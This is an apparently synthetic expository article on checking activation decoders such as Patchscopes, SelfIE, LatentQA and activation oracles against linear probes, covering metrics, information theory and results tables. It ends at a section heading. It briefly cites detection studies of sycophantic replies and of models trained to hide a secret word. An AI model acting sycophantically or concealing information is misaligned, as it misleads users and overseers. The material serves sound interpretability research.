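# Checking text decoders of language-model activations against linear probes

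## Linear probes, text decoders and how one is checked against the other

Text decoders of activations are language models that take in the numbers another language model computes internally and write sentences about them. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) and *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) showed that an ordinary model can do this with no extra training. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a model to do it in *LatentQA*. They objected that most tools for studying neural networks return circuits, vectors or single numbers, which a person must then interpret, rather than English text.

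Language models write fluent English about almost anything, so a reader needs an independent way to check whether a decoder's description of an activation is right. One common check is a linear probe, a much simpler tool that predicts a single attribute, such as whether a text is favourable, from the same activation. If a probe can find the attribute, a good decoder should be able to report it.

### Activations and the residual stream

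A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In a model with eight billion parameters, an activation typically has a few thousand entries.

A layer does not start afresh. It adds its result to the vector it received, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Chen and colleagues write out one layer of a transformer, the standard design, like this:

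$$\hat h^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{MSA}^{\ell}(h^{\ell-1}), \qquad h^{\ell} = \hat h^{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(\hat h^{\ell})$$

Here $h^{\ell}$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. MSA is multi-headed self-attention, which brings in information from other tokens. MLP is a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

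Attention lets the activation at a late token carry information about the whole text before it, so a single vector near the end of a film review may hold the gist of the review. Chen and colleagues hypothesize that a vector from one layer may still make sense at another because all layers write into the same running sum. Decoders depend on this whenever they move a vector from a middle layer of one run to an early layer of another.

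### Fitting a linear probe

Suppose the question is whether a model's activations separate favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. A researcher runs the model, here the target model, on a few thousand reviews and saves one activation from each, always from the same layer and the same position, for instance the last token. Each review has a label, $y=1$ for favourable and $y=0$ for unfavourable. On part of this collection the researcher fits a logistic regression:

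$$P(y=1\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

The vector $w$ holds one weight for each entry of the activation $h$, and $b$ is a constant. Fitting means choosing $w$ and $b$ to make the known labels as probable as possible, that is, to minimise

$$-\sum_j \big[\,y_j\log p_j+(1-y_j)\log(1-p_j)\,\big]$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the formula gives for review $j$. Most researchers add a penalty on large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights and a few hundred examples can fit noise. The target model itself does not change at any point. In geometric terms $w$ is a direction, and the probe measures how far an activation lies along it.

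The researcher then applies the probe to held-out reviews, which played no part in the fitting. Only this second score counts.

For attributes with more than two values, the probe has a set of weights for each value and picks the most probable value. Ghandeharioun and colleagues fitted such probes at every layer to predict, for example, a country's currency from the activation at the last token of the country's name. Six of their twelve tasks had fewer than 40 examples, so they used three-fold cross-validation, fitting on two thirds of the data, testing on the remaining third, and repeating until each third had been tested. Chen and colleagues used a different form of probe to predict the state of an object in a text-based game. They took the model's activations $c_+$ for a sentence stating the true state and $c_-$ for one stating a false state, and used 9,500 examples to fit a matrix $W$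 so that $c_+^{T}Wh$ would exceed $c_-^{T}Wh$. This probe is still linear in the activation $h$, but it is not a plain logistic regression.

Researchers usually report one of two scores. Accuracy is the share of held-out cases that the method gets right, which for a yes/no probe means setting a cut-off, normally at a probability of one half. The AUC (area under the curve) needs no cut-off. Take every possible pair of one positive and one negative case; the AUC is the share of pairs in which the positive case has the higher score $s$, with ties counting half:

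$$\mathrm{AUC}=P(s_+>s_-)+\tfrac12P(s_+=s_-)$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Decoders that need no training

A Patchscope needs two model runs. In the first, the model reads a source text and the researcher saves one activation. In the second, the model reads a different prompt containing a placeholder, and the researcher overwrites the placeholder's vector at a chosen layer with the saved one, a step called patching. The model then generates text as usual. To extract a country's largest city, Ghandeharioun and colleagues save the activation at "States" in a passage that mentions the United States and patch it in at "x" in the prompt "The largest city in x". The extraction has worked if the continuation includes "New York City". Researchers patch in the vector unchanged when both runs use the same model, but they can apply a mapping to it first when the models differ.

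The second run has no access to the source text, so information from that text can reach the answer only through the vector. But the layers above the patch still process the vector. It may encode New York, or it may encode only the United States, with the later layers supplying the city. Ghandeharioun and colleagues accept this and claim only that their method shows what a model can decode from the vector with further computation, not that the vector stores all of it.

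SelfIE works in much the same way but uses a more general request. Chen and colleagues gave LLaMA-2-70B-Chat five copies of a placeholder in place of the user's message, and began the model's reply with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". At layer 3 they replaced all five placeholder vectors with the activation. The model then summarises the activation as if it were the user's message.

It also tends to keep writing. Given a summary such as "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", one cannot tell by looking whether the activation held the whole thought or only the mountain. Chen and colleagues therefore compute a relevancy score for each generated word $t_i$. It is the word's probability with the activation in place minus its probability without it, given the same prompt $I$ and the same preceding words:

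$$\text{relevancy}(t_i)=P(t_i\mid I,t_{<i},h)-P(t_i\mid I,t_{<i})$$

If a word scores near zero, the decoder would have produced it even without the activation. A high score means the word depends on the activation, though the word may still be wrong.

### Decoders trained on activations

An off-the-shelf model was never trained on inputs that contain a mid-layer activation in place of a word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes this mismatch as the weakness of Patchscopes-style methods that LatentQA addresses by fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a particular task).

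Strictly, LatentQA is the task of answering open-ended questions about activations. To make training data, Pan and colleagues put an instruction, such as one to adopt a persona, before an ordinary user message and had a GPT model write question-answer pairs about the instruction. The decoder starts as a copy of the target model. It receives the target model's activations in place of words, followed by a question, and is trained to produce the written answer. In some examples the activations come only from the text after the instruction, so the decoder has to rely on the instruction's effect on those activations. The decoder normally receives one layer's vectors for all the tokens, whereas a Patchscope receives a single vector.

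This data may not teach a decoder to read activations. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, judged that the answers to the data's questions are often hard to extract from activations, in which case training may reward plausible guessing.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, kept the question-and-answer format but widened the training, and gave the resulting general-purpose decoders the name activation oracles. The prompt to an oracle contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, one placeholder token for each activation (they use a plain question mark), and a question. After the oracle's second layer, the vector $h_i$ at each placeholder changes as follows, where $v_i$ is the activation to be read:

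$$h_i' = h_i+\lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

Dividing $v_i$ by its length leaves only its direction. Multiplying by the length of $h_i$ makes it as long as the vector already there, and the two are then added. Activations from any layer, and differences between two activations, are therefore injected at the same strength. Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing the existing vector, as in LatentQA, but during training the vectors at the placeholder positions grew by a factor of 20 when they injected after the first layer and 100,000 when they injected after the second. Adding vectors of matched length fixed this. It also affects comparisons with probes, because the oracle never receives the activation's original length, which an ordinary linear probe can use.

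The training set has about a million examples of three kinds:

- 64,000 questions about system prompts, the hidden instructions that set up a chatbot, from the LatentQA data. A typical question is about the assistant's tone.
- 336,000 yes/no questions from seven existing classification datasets, 48,000 from each. They cover true and false statements, factual relations, sentiment, gender, whether one sentence follows from another, named entities and verb tense.
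- 600,000 context-prediction examples, in which the oracle must produce the words that came just before or just after the activations. The text comes half from web pages and half from chat logs, and needs no labels.

The activations come from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the target model. Anthropic, whose staff took part in the work, hopes the mixture will provide probes "on demand". A linear probe needs a new labelled dataset for every attribute, whereas a user of an oracle only has to write a question. An oracle takes more compute to run, since it must do a full pass for each word it generates, while a probe does one multiplication.

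Natural language autoencoders describe an activation without being asked a question about it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) give the describing model a fixed prompt containing one special token. They replace that token's embedding (its vector before the first layer) with the activation, scaled by a constant, and the model writes a free-form description. A copy of the target model produced nonsense without further training, so they first trained it on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each activation. Later training rewards descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activation.

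How the activation vector is inserted seems to matter. When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on the open model Qwen3-8B, every run that replaced the embedding in the autoencoder style did clearly worse than the runs that used the additive formula. However, they did not compare the two methods formally, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made replacement work with a different training method.

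### One film review, two readings

One of the yes/no datasets is SST-2, a collection of labelled phrases from film reviews, including the unfavourable fragment "contains no wit, only labored gags". Suppose a researcher runs Qwen3-8B on this fragment and saves the activation near its end at layer 18, halfway up the model.

The sentiment probe multiplies this vector by its weights and adds its constant. If the sum is −2.2 (an invented figure), the formula gives a probability of 0.10 that the review is favourable, so the probe classifies it as unfavourable. The probe can only output a number on this one scale.

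The researcher gives the oracle the prompt "Layer 18: ? Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's first two layers process the prompt, the researcher's code adds the rescaled activation at the first question mark. The remaining layers then run as usual and predict the next word, which should be "No". The researcher could use the same activation to ask about the tense of the verb or the subject of the film. An autoencoder would instead produce a few short paragraphs about the passage, which might or might not mention its scornful tone.

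Like the probe, the oracle was trained on labelled sentiment data, since its training included 48,000 sentiment questions built from SST-2. A harder test uses attributes that were absent from the oracle's training. Karvonen and colleagues set aside seven further datasets for this, including ones for news topics and language identification.

The oracle might also arrive at "No" through text inversion, which means recovering the surrounding text from the activation and reasoning from that text. Here it would recover the words "no wit" and infer the sentiment from them. The answer would be correct and drawn from the activation, but the target model may never have judged the sentiment itself. Context prediction trains the oracle to recover text, because half of those examples require it to produce the preceding words. Karvonen and colleagues gave the oracle a single activation in two thirds of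 the classification examples because inversion would solve many of the tasks if it had the whole sequence.

### Turning sentences into scores

A probe's output is already a number. A decoder's output needs a marking scheme, and the scheme can move the result a good deal.

The simplest method is string matching, which counts an answer as right if the expected word appears in it. For questions about invented people, Karvonen and colleagues ignored capital letters and accepted a short list of equivalents, such as "hockey" for "ice hockey". String matching takes little compute and anyone can repeat it, but it doesn't account for meaning, so "This is not a positive review" would match "positive". Researchers often check only the first 20 tokens, and Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* that this penalises a model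 that gives its answer later.

Another option is to let a second language model judge the answer. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, scored the same answers both ways. Their target models had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it, and the oracle had to name the word. In one condition, a standard oracle produced the exact word 94% of the time, and oracles trained on models with that same secret did so 35% of the time. When Claude Sonnet marked the answers and also accepted close clues and associated words, the figures were 99% and 51%, so the gap between the two kinds of oracle shrank from 59 points to 48. Bersia and Gaintseva also recorded the probability and rank that the oracle gave to the secret word, which can show that the oracle considered the word likely even when it did not produce it. However, Bauer and colleagues found language-model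 judges noisy on open-ended answers.

For yes/no questions, the decoder's text doesn't need to be graded. Before it picks a word, a model gives every candidate a raw score, called a logit. The "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit can serve as the decoder's score, just as $w\cdot h+b$ serves as the probe's. This is useful when a decoder favors one answer, as Bauer and colleagues show with oracles built on Qwen, which tend to answer "No" to everything. On a test for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance, but its AUC was 0.83.

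Both can be true if, for example, the margins are −1 and −2 for two sycophantic replies and −3 and −4 for two honest ones. All four margins are negative, so the oracle answers "No" every time and is right half the time, but both sycophantic replies rank above both honest ones, so the AUC is 1. AUC is the fairer measure for comparing an oracle with a probe, because fitting gives the probe a sensible cut-off and the oracle may not have one. But a high AUC doesn't help someone who reads only the oracle's answers, which here are all "No".

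Patchscopes raises a different difficulty, because the method does not fix the layer at which the vector goes in. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried every layer of the receiving model and marked an example right if the answer appeared in any of the resulting texts. For GPT-J, the model in that experiment, this gave the Patchscope 28 attempts, one for each layer, while the probe had one. The probe had an advantage too, since it chooses from a fixed list of answers and the Patchscope has to produce the right words unaided. Even so, many attempts can make a poor method look good. If each of 32 texts had an independent 5% chance of mentioning the right answer by luck, the chance that at least one did would be about 81% ($1-0.95^{32}$). Real outputs from neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the true inflation will be smaller.

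Li and colleagues tested Patchscopes on six kinds of factual question with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.73 when any layer could supply the answer, and from 0.04 to 0.22 with a single receiving layer. On the question of which sport an athlete plays, it fell from 0.73 to 0.22. The change in marking rule doesn't explain all of the drop, because the first set of figures averages over activations from fifteen layers of the target model and the second uses only one of them. The single receiving layer may also have been a poor choice.

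Li and colleagues got cleaner evidence by training a target model on invented people with randomly assigned tastes. Patchscopes scored 0.24 on favourite sport and 0.27 on favourite board game, but 0.10 or less on country, food, drink and music. A LatentQA decoder, which gave one answer per question, scored 0.08 on sport and 0.01 on board games. Li and colleagues attribute Patchscopes' higher scores on sport and board games to chance, because there are few well-known ones and one of its many outputs is likely to name the right one.

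## What agreement or disagreement with a probe can show

Suppose the sentiment probe and the oracle both classify the film review as unfavourable from the same activation. How far the probe's result confirms the oracle's depends on what information could have reached each of them, and by what route.

### The limit on what a decoder can report

Write $A$ for the attribute, $h$ for the activation and $T$ for the decoder's text. The mutual information between the attribute and the text is

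$$I(A;T)=H(A)-H(A\mid T)$$

where $H(A)$ is the uncertainty about the attribute before one reads the text, in bits, and $H(A\mid T)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the reviews are favourable, $H(A)$ is one bit. A decoder that answers correctly 90% of the time on both kinds of review leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so its answers carry 0.53 bits.

If the researcher fixes the question and the decoder's weights in advance, the text depends only on the activation and on the random noise of sampling words. A standard result, the data processing inequality, then gives

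$$I(A;T)\le I(A;h)$$

Anyone who has the activation can run the decoder on it, so the text cannot carry more about the attribute than the activation does.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied the same inequality to the earlier step from sentence to activations. A language model computes its activations from a sentence, so they cannot contain more information about a word's part of speech than the sentence does. This limit holds only when a single target model reads all the texts. If the attribute differs between target models, such as a secret word that each one learned in training, the activations can contain information that the text lacks.

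The condition about the question is easy to violate. Suppose a researcher asks "What did the critic dislike?" about the unfavourable reviews and "What did the critic praise?" about the favourable ones. A decoder could get every case right from the question alone, without using the activation. When the question $Q$ varies, the upper bound on $I(A;T)$ is $I(A;h,Q)$, which may be much higher than $I(A;h)$.

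The length of a prompt can also leak the answer. An activation oracle's prompt contains one placeholder for each activation, so its length shows how many tokens the researcher selected. If unfavourable reviews run longer, the oracle can use the number of placeholders to guess whether a review is unfavourable. Asking the same questions of every case, with the same number of activations, removes both problems, and a run without activations can detect leaks that remain. The decoder's weights can also leak answers if the test cases were in its training data.

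### Why a decoder can still beat a linear probe

The inequality compares the decoder with everything the activation holds, and a linear probe may extract only a small part of that. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a set $\mathcal V$ of permitted predictors:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(A\mid h)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log f[h](A)\big],\qquad I_{\mathcal V}(h\to A)=H_{\mathcal V}(A\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(A\mid h)$$

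The first expression is the lowest average log loss that any permitted predictor can reach, where $f[h](A)$ is the probability the predictor gives to the true value. The symbol $\varnothing$ means the predictor receives no input. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If $\mathcal V$ contains only logistic regressions, usable information is what a linear probe measures.

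An activation can carry much more information about a label than a linear probe can use. Suppose a review's wording is warm or cold, its tone is sincere or sarcastic, and the activation has one direction for each. The verdict is favourable when the wording is warm and sincere or cold and sarcastic. If all four combinations are equally common, the activation determines the verdict, which is one bit of information. But no weighted sum of the two directions helps a logistic regression predict the verdict, so the linearly usable information is zero. A text decoder has further layers in which it can combine the two directions.

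Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the original message, because unlimited computation could recover one from the other, but a reader with limited computation learns nothing from it. Decryption creates usable information, so the data processing inequality does not hold for usable information. A decoder's layers can likewise make information in an activation usable.

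A linear probe fitted to a few thousand labelled cases may well predict an attribute better than an oracle with fixed weights. Enlarging the predictor family $\mathcal V$ cannot raise the best achievable loss, but the oracle is a single predictor that was not fitted to that attribute.

Researchers disagree about what it means when a stronger predictor does better. Pimentel and colleagues argue for always using the most accurate probe, because any probe's log loss overstates the remaining uncertainty. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on $I(A;h)$, and a better probe gives a tighter one. On this view, an accurate decoder is simply a good probe. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, reply that the purpose of probing is not to estimate mutual information, which is the same for an encrypted document as for a readable one. They regard the choice of predictors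 as a hypothesis about how a model arranges its information. Their position seems more useful for checking decoders, since a decoder may infer an attribute that the target model never infers.

### What a decoder might add

The sarcasm example is a nonlinear readout. Labels for the attribute exist, and the probe fails only because it is linear. A small neural network fitted to the same labels might do as well as the decoder, so it is worth fitting one before crediting the decoder with more than a nonlinear readout.

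A decoder can also bring up attributes that nobody labelled. Belinkov (2021) points out in the survey *Probing Classifiers* that researchers must choose a property before they can probe for it, and that existing datasets restrict the choice, often to English. A decoder's free-form description might mention that a review reads like an advertisement, even if nobody had thought to check for that. Researchers could then label some reviews for this attribute and fit a probe to test the decoder's suggestion.

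Some descriptions combine attributes. If a review praises the lead actor and attacks the director, separate probes for praise, blame, actors and directors could all give high scores without showing who gets the blame. A probe for "blames the director" could show this, but it would need its own labels, and ten yes/no attributes have 1,024 combinations. If the separate probes' outputs determine the combination, the decoder only puts them into a readable sentence.

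A decoder's world knowledge is different because it is not information about the target model. Asked about currency, a decoder can turn an activation that identifies Japan into "yen", much as a Patchscope's later layers may supply "New York City" for the United States. Li and colleagues warn that when a decoder knows things its target does not, it may make up answers from its own knowledge. The information bound cannot be used to detect this, because a country determines its currency. An activation that identifies Japan therefore carries full mutual information about the currency, even if the target model never learned it.

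### The four possible results

In the table, a probe "reads" an attribute if it predicts it on held-out cases better than suitable controls do.

| Probe reads it | Decoder gives it correctly | Simplest explanation | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The decoder reads the attribute from the activation | Text inversion; a question that gives the answer away; a side cue that both methods use |
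| Yes | No | The decoder misses something the activation holds | A misread question; a bias towards "No"; marking that rejects a correct answer; a probe that uses a side cue |
| No | Yes | The activation holds the attribute in nonlinear form | Text inversion; the decoder's world knowledge; a question that gives the answer away; too few labels to fit the probe |
| No | No | The activation lacks the attribute | Two methods that are both too weak; information at another token or layer; wrong labels |

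Agreement is weaker evidence when the two methods learned from the same data. The oracle's sentiment questions came from SST-2, which would normally also supply the probe's labels. If unfavourable fragments in SST-2 tend to be shorter, both methods could learn to use length, and they would then agree in wrongly labelling short favourable fragments as unfavourable.

When only the probe succeeds, the problem may be how the activation is fed into the decoder. For example, the attribute may depend on the vector's length, which the decoder never receives. When only the decoder succeeds, the obvious suspicion is text inversion, where the decoder reconstructs the input text from the activation and infers the answer from it. An input-only baseline, which gives a language model just the text and the question, helps to assess this. When both fail, that is weak evidence that the activation lacks the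 information, because a stronger method might still succeed.

### The probe can mislead too

A probe with enough weights can learn a task from its labels, whatever the target model does. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, an early language model, with probes that label each word's part of speech. They built a control task by randomly assigning each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, so "run" might count as a preposition in every sentence. The tags follow no rule, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

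A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network was slightly more accurate on real tags, but it learned random tags nearly as well. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 points against 31.4).

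Control tasks don't suit every probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a prompted language model as the probe, similar to today's decoders. The probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, and by Hewitt and Liang's measure it would have been the least selective in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that activations contain nothing useful for predicting random labels. That assumption looks doubtful, because the activations usually identify the word, which is all the control task requires.

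Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to build them for whole sentences. This difficulty applies to sentiment, which is a property of whole sentences.

High selectivity is weaker evidence that activations encode a property than *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests. A sentiment probe that relies on review length would do well on real labels and badly on random ones, so it would be selective without detecting sentiment. A better control preserves the link between the labels and the suspected cue but breaks their other links. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether patching in a state from a chain of written reasoning will succeed. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control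 therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes outperform it, by an average AUC margin of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model. For film reviews, one could shuffle the labels among reviews of equal length.

Even a selective probe may detect information that the target model does not use. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who trained models on data in which a linguistic property never varied and so could not help with the task. Probes could still predict the property from the models' activations. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from activations by repeatedly fitting linear probes and deleting the directions they found. Deleting a property that probes predicted accurately did not always hurt the model's predictions much. But Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe's gradients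 to adjust activations and improved a model's handling of subject-verb agreement, so that model seemed to use the information. So if a decoder's free-form description omits an attribute that a probe reads, the decoder may have missed it, or the target model may not use it.

### Testing whether the decoder adds anything

Take an invented test of 1,000 reviews. The probe classifies 900 correctly and the decoder 800. It is tempting to conclude that the decoder adds nothing, but the totals do not settle it, because they leave open which cases each method gets wrong. Here are two decoders that both score 800:

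| | Both right | Only probe right | Only decoder right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping decoder | 800 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Complementary decoder | 740 | 160 | 60 | 40 |

The overlapping decoder corrects none of the probe's 100 errors, so it is wrong whenever it disagrees with the probe. The complementary decoder corrects 60 of them. Both decoders are ten percentage points less accurate than the probe, so the difference in accuracy doesn't distinguish them.

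To tell them apart, a researcher can fit a small classifier to the probe's score $s$ and the decoder's score $d$, such as its yes/no logit margin, and compare it with a classifier that has the probe's score alone:

$$P(y=1)=\sigma(\alpha+\beta s)\qquad\text{against}\qquad P(y=1)=\sigma(\alpha'+\beta' s+\gamma d)$$

The test needs three separate sets of cases: one to fit the probe, one to fit both small classifiers, and one to compare the classifiers. Fitting the small classifiers on the probe's training cases would make the probe look more reliable than it is and give the decoder too little weight.

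The probe's score matters as well as its yes/no answer. When the complementary decoder disagrees with the probe, the probe is right 160 times and the decoder 60, so a classifier given only their yes/no answers would normally follow the probe and stay at 900 correct. But if the probe's score is close to the cut-off in 250 cases, and the probe gets 160 of those right while the decoder gets 190, following the decoder in those cases alone raises the total to 930. If the decoder corrects 60 errors there and introduces 30 new ones, coin flips would produce a split at least that favourable about one time in a thousand. No such rule can raise the total above 900 when the probe is combined with the overlapping decoder.

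It's better to report log loss alongside accuracy, because a decoder can make a classifier's probabilities more accurate without changing any of its answers. With a balanced attribute and errors spread evenly over both classes, the complementary decoder's yes/no answers add about 0.055 bits of information per case to the probe's. The overlapping decoder is wrong whenever it disagrees with the probe, but it still adds about 0.016 bits because each disagreement confirms that the probe is right.

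The comparison follows the conditional probing of Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues. They fit one predictor to a baseline $B$ and another to the baseline together with a new source $R$, and the difference in log loss estimates

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to A\mid B)=H_{\mathcal V}(A\mid B)-H_{\mathcal V}(A\mid B,R)$$

Subtracting a baseline's score from a source's score penalises the source for lacking information the baseline already provides. When Hewitt and colleagues measured coarse part-of-speech information in ELMo this way, with the bare word as baseline, the first layer had 0.20 bits and the second had 0.16. When they included the word in both predictors, the layers had 0.22 and 0.20 bits. Half of the apparent decline between layers arose because the second layer retained less information about the word itself.

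Tests of decoders can use either the probe's score or the whole activation as the baseline. The whole activation is stricter because it lets the classifier relearn any linear readout that the original probe missed. Even with this baseline, a gain doesn't identify its cause, since text inversion and world knowledge can both improve the classifier by helping the decoder answer correctly.

### Turning a prompted decoder into a probe

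Probes and decoders are less separate than these comparisons suggest. For vision-language models, which answer questions about images, de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, show how to turn a prompted decoder into a linear probe. In these models an image encoder converts a picture into a series of vectors, and a language model reads them together with a question. Once the question is fixed, the answer depends only on the image vectors, and a first-order Taylor expansion approximates that dependence with a linear function. Averaged over a few images, this gives a score for each possible answer word $t$:

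$$z_t=w_t^{\top}J_q(\bar v-\bar v_0)$$

Here $\bar v$ is the average of the vectors that cover an object, and $\bar v_0$ is its mean over the sample images. The matrix $J_q$ holds the average rate at which the language model's late-layer output changes with $\bar v$ under question $q$, and $w_t$ is the row for word $t$ in the model's final matrix. The score is linear in $\bar v$, as in any linear probe, but its weights come from the question and the model's own computation. For open questions such as an object's colour, we can therefore estimate the weights from random images without labels.

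On the open model Qwen3-VL-4B, de Senneville and colleagues compared this probe with an ordinary one trained on 16 labelled images of each concept. The percentages are for choosing among four options:

| | Trained probe | Linearised decoder | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.0 | 72.5 | 90.0 |
| Material | 63.6 | 78.9 | 89.5 |
| Shape | 51.9 | 65.5 | 74.2 |
| Activity | 80.3 | 84.9 | 90.2 |
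| Object name | 86.8 | 78.7 | 82.3 |

Sixteen images per concept is a small training set, which favours the linearised decoder. Even so, the trained probe beat the full model at naming objects, so asking a model a question does not always extract everything a probe can read. The linearised decoder can also give answers that were not in its sample. Across 1,313 such object names, it was right 24.3% of the time and the full model 28.5%.

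The full model usually beats its linearised version, but nonlinear readout may not fully explain the difference. The model recognised whether a person was laughing 95.1% of the time, while the best linear method reached 65.9%. All the linear methods used one vector averaged over the whole person, and a face covers only a few of the image vectors. De Senneville and colleagues suggest that the averaging may have diluted the information, in which case the probes failed partly because of their input.

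Question wording caused another failure. When asked "What state is this in?" about objects that might be open, empty or wet, the model gave answers such as "California", and its accuracy fell to 0.1%. The linearised decoder made the same mistake. With the question "Which word best describes the state of the {object name}?", the linearised decoder's permitted answers no longer included US states.

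The linearised decoder's directions also affect the model's behaviour. Moving an object's vectors along them changed the model's reported colour to the intended one in 83.5% of attempts, compared with 26.0% for directions from the probe trained on 16 images per colour and 57.0% for those from one trained on 256. The language model that supplies the decoder's directions is part of the target model. An activation oracle is a separately fine-tuned model, so linearising one would reveal the directions that the oracle uses, which the target model might not use.

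## First comparisons with probes: Patchscopes, SelfIE and LatentQA

The papers that introduced Patchscopes, SelfIE and LatentQA in 2024 each compared the new decoder with a linear probe and reported that the decoder did as well or better. But the comparisons were rarely on equal terms, because the probes usually had very little labelled data, and the LatentQA comparison used scores from a probe on a different target model.

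### Extracting facts about a named subject

Patchscopes and LatentQA share a test that uses facts collected by Hernandez and colleagues. Each fact is a triple of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (United States, largest city, New York City). The decoder or probe receives activations from a text that names the subject and has to supply the object.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues began with 33 relations, 8 commonsense and 25 factual. For each subject-relation-object triple, they sampled five passages that mention the subject from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut each passage to at most 20 tokens, ran GPT-J on it and saved the activation at the last token of the subject's name. To decode the activation, they used prompts like "The largest city in x" and counted an answer as correct if the object appeared within 20 generated tokens. They compared this method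 with a logistic probe for each layer. Twelve relations, with 1,453 examples in total, had enough data for the main comparison.

The Patchscope did significantly better than the probe on six relations, significantly worse on one (the category an object belongs to) and about equally well on five. Pan and colleagues then used six of the factual relations to test their LatentQA decoder on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They left out company CEOs because several answers were outdated, and the commonsense relations because some questions had more than one valid answer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

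| Relation | Probe, GPT-J | Patchscope, GPT-J | Patchscope, Llama 3 | LatentQA decoder, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit's inside colour | 37.4 | 38.0 | – | – |
| Fruit's outside colour | 35.5 | 71.0 | – | – |
| Object's category | 65.6 | 54.8 | – | – |
| Substance's phase | 73.8 | 91.9 | – | – |
| Task done with a tool | 10.1 | 48.1 | – | – |
| Company's CEO | 5.0 | 47.8 | – | – |
| Country's currency | 17.7 | 51.0 | 24.3 | 86.9 |
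| Food's country | 5.1 | 63.8 | 36.2 | 68.9 |
| Athlete's position | 75.9 | 72.2 | 51.0 | 65.2 |
| Athlete's sport | 53.8 | 46.3 | 28.9 | 90.4 |
| Company's product | 58.9 | 63.2 | 28.0 | 71.5 |
| Star's constellation | 17.5 | 18.4 | 24.6 | 39.2 |

Ghandeharioun and colleagues concluded that a well-chosen prompt can usually extract the attribute from an activation taken out of its context. Pan and colleagues found that their decoder beat the probe by 32.2 percentage points on average and the Patchscope by 38.2. They suggested that a language model does better than a linear probe at this task because it is more capable.

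### What held the probe back

A logistic probe can only predict answers that occurred in its training examples. This is a serious limitation for capital cities. Almost every country has its own capital, so the correct answer for a held-out country is normally one the probe cannot predict. The limitation hardly matters for the phase of a substance, since the same few answers recur across examples.

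In an appendix, Ghandeharioun and colleagues report seven more relations on which the probe scored 0 at every layer, including capitals, largest cities, people's fathers and superheroes' archenemies. They left these out of the main comparison and attributed the zeros to a shortage of training examples. The Patchscope scored between 13.6% and 67.8% on the same relations. Training on more countries would not have helped the probe, because each added country would also add a new capital to learn. The CEO relation, which stayed in the main comparison, has much the same problem, and this probably explains the probe's score of 5.0% on it.

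The matrix probe that Chen and colleagues fitted for SelfIE avoids this problem because it can score a candidate answer that never occurred in training. A probe of that kind could at least have scored the capitals.

The probes also had too little data where the answers did repeat. On the six relations with fewer than 40 examples, cross-validation left at most 26 for fitting. The Patchscope needed no labels, which is an advantage when none are available. But the performance of a probe fitted to 26 examples is weak evidence of how much a linear probe could read from the activation.

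The choice of examples also favoured the decoder. Ghandeharioun and colleagues kept a triple only if GPT-J produced the object when the prompt contained the subject's name as ordinary text. This filter is reasonable for testing whether activations hold what the model knows, but it also means that GPT-J could answer every remaining question from the name alone. A vector that only identified the subject was therefore enough for the Patchscope, whereas the probe had to learn the link between subjects and objects from its training examples.

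### Attempts and layers

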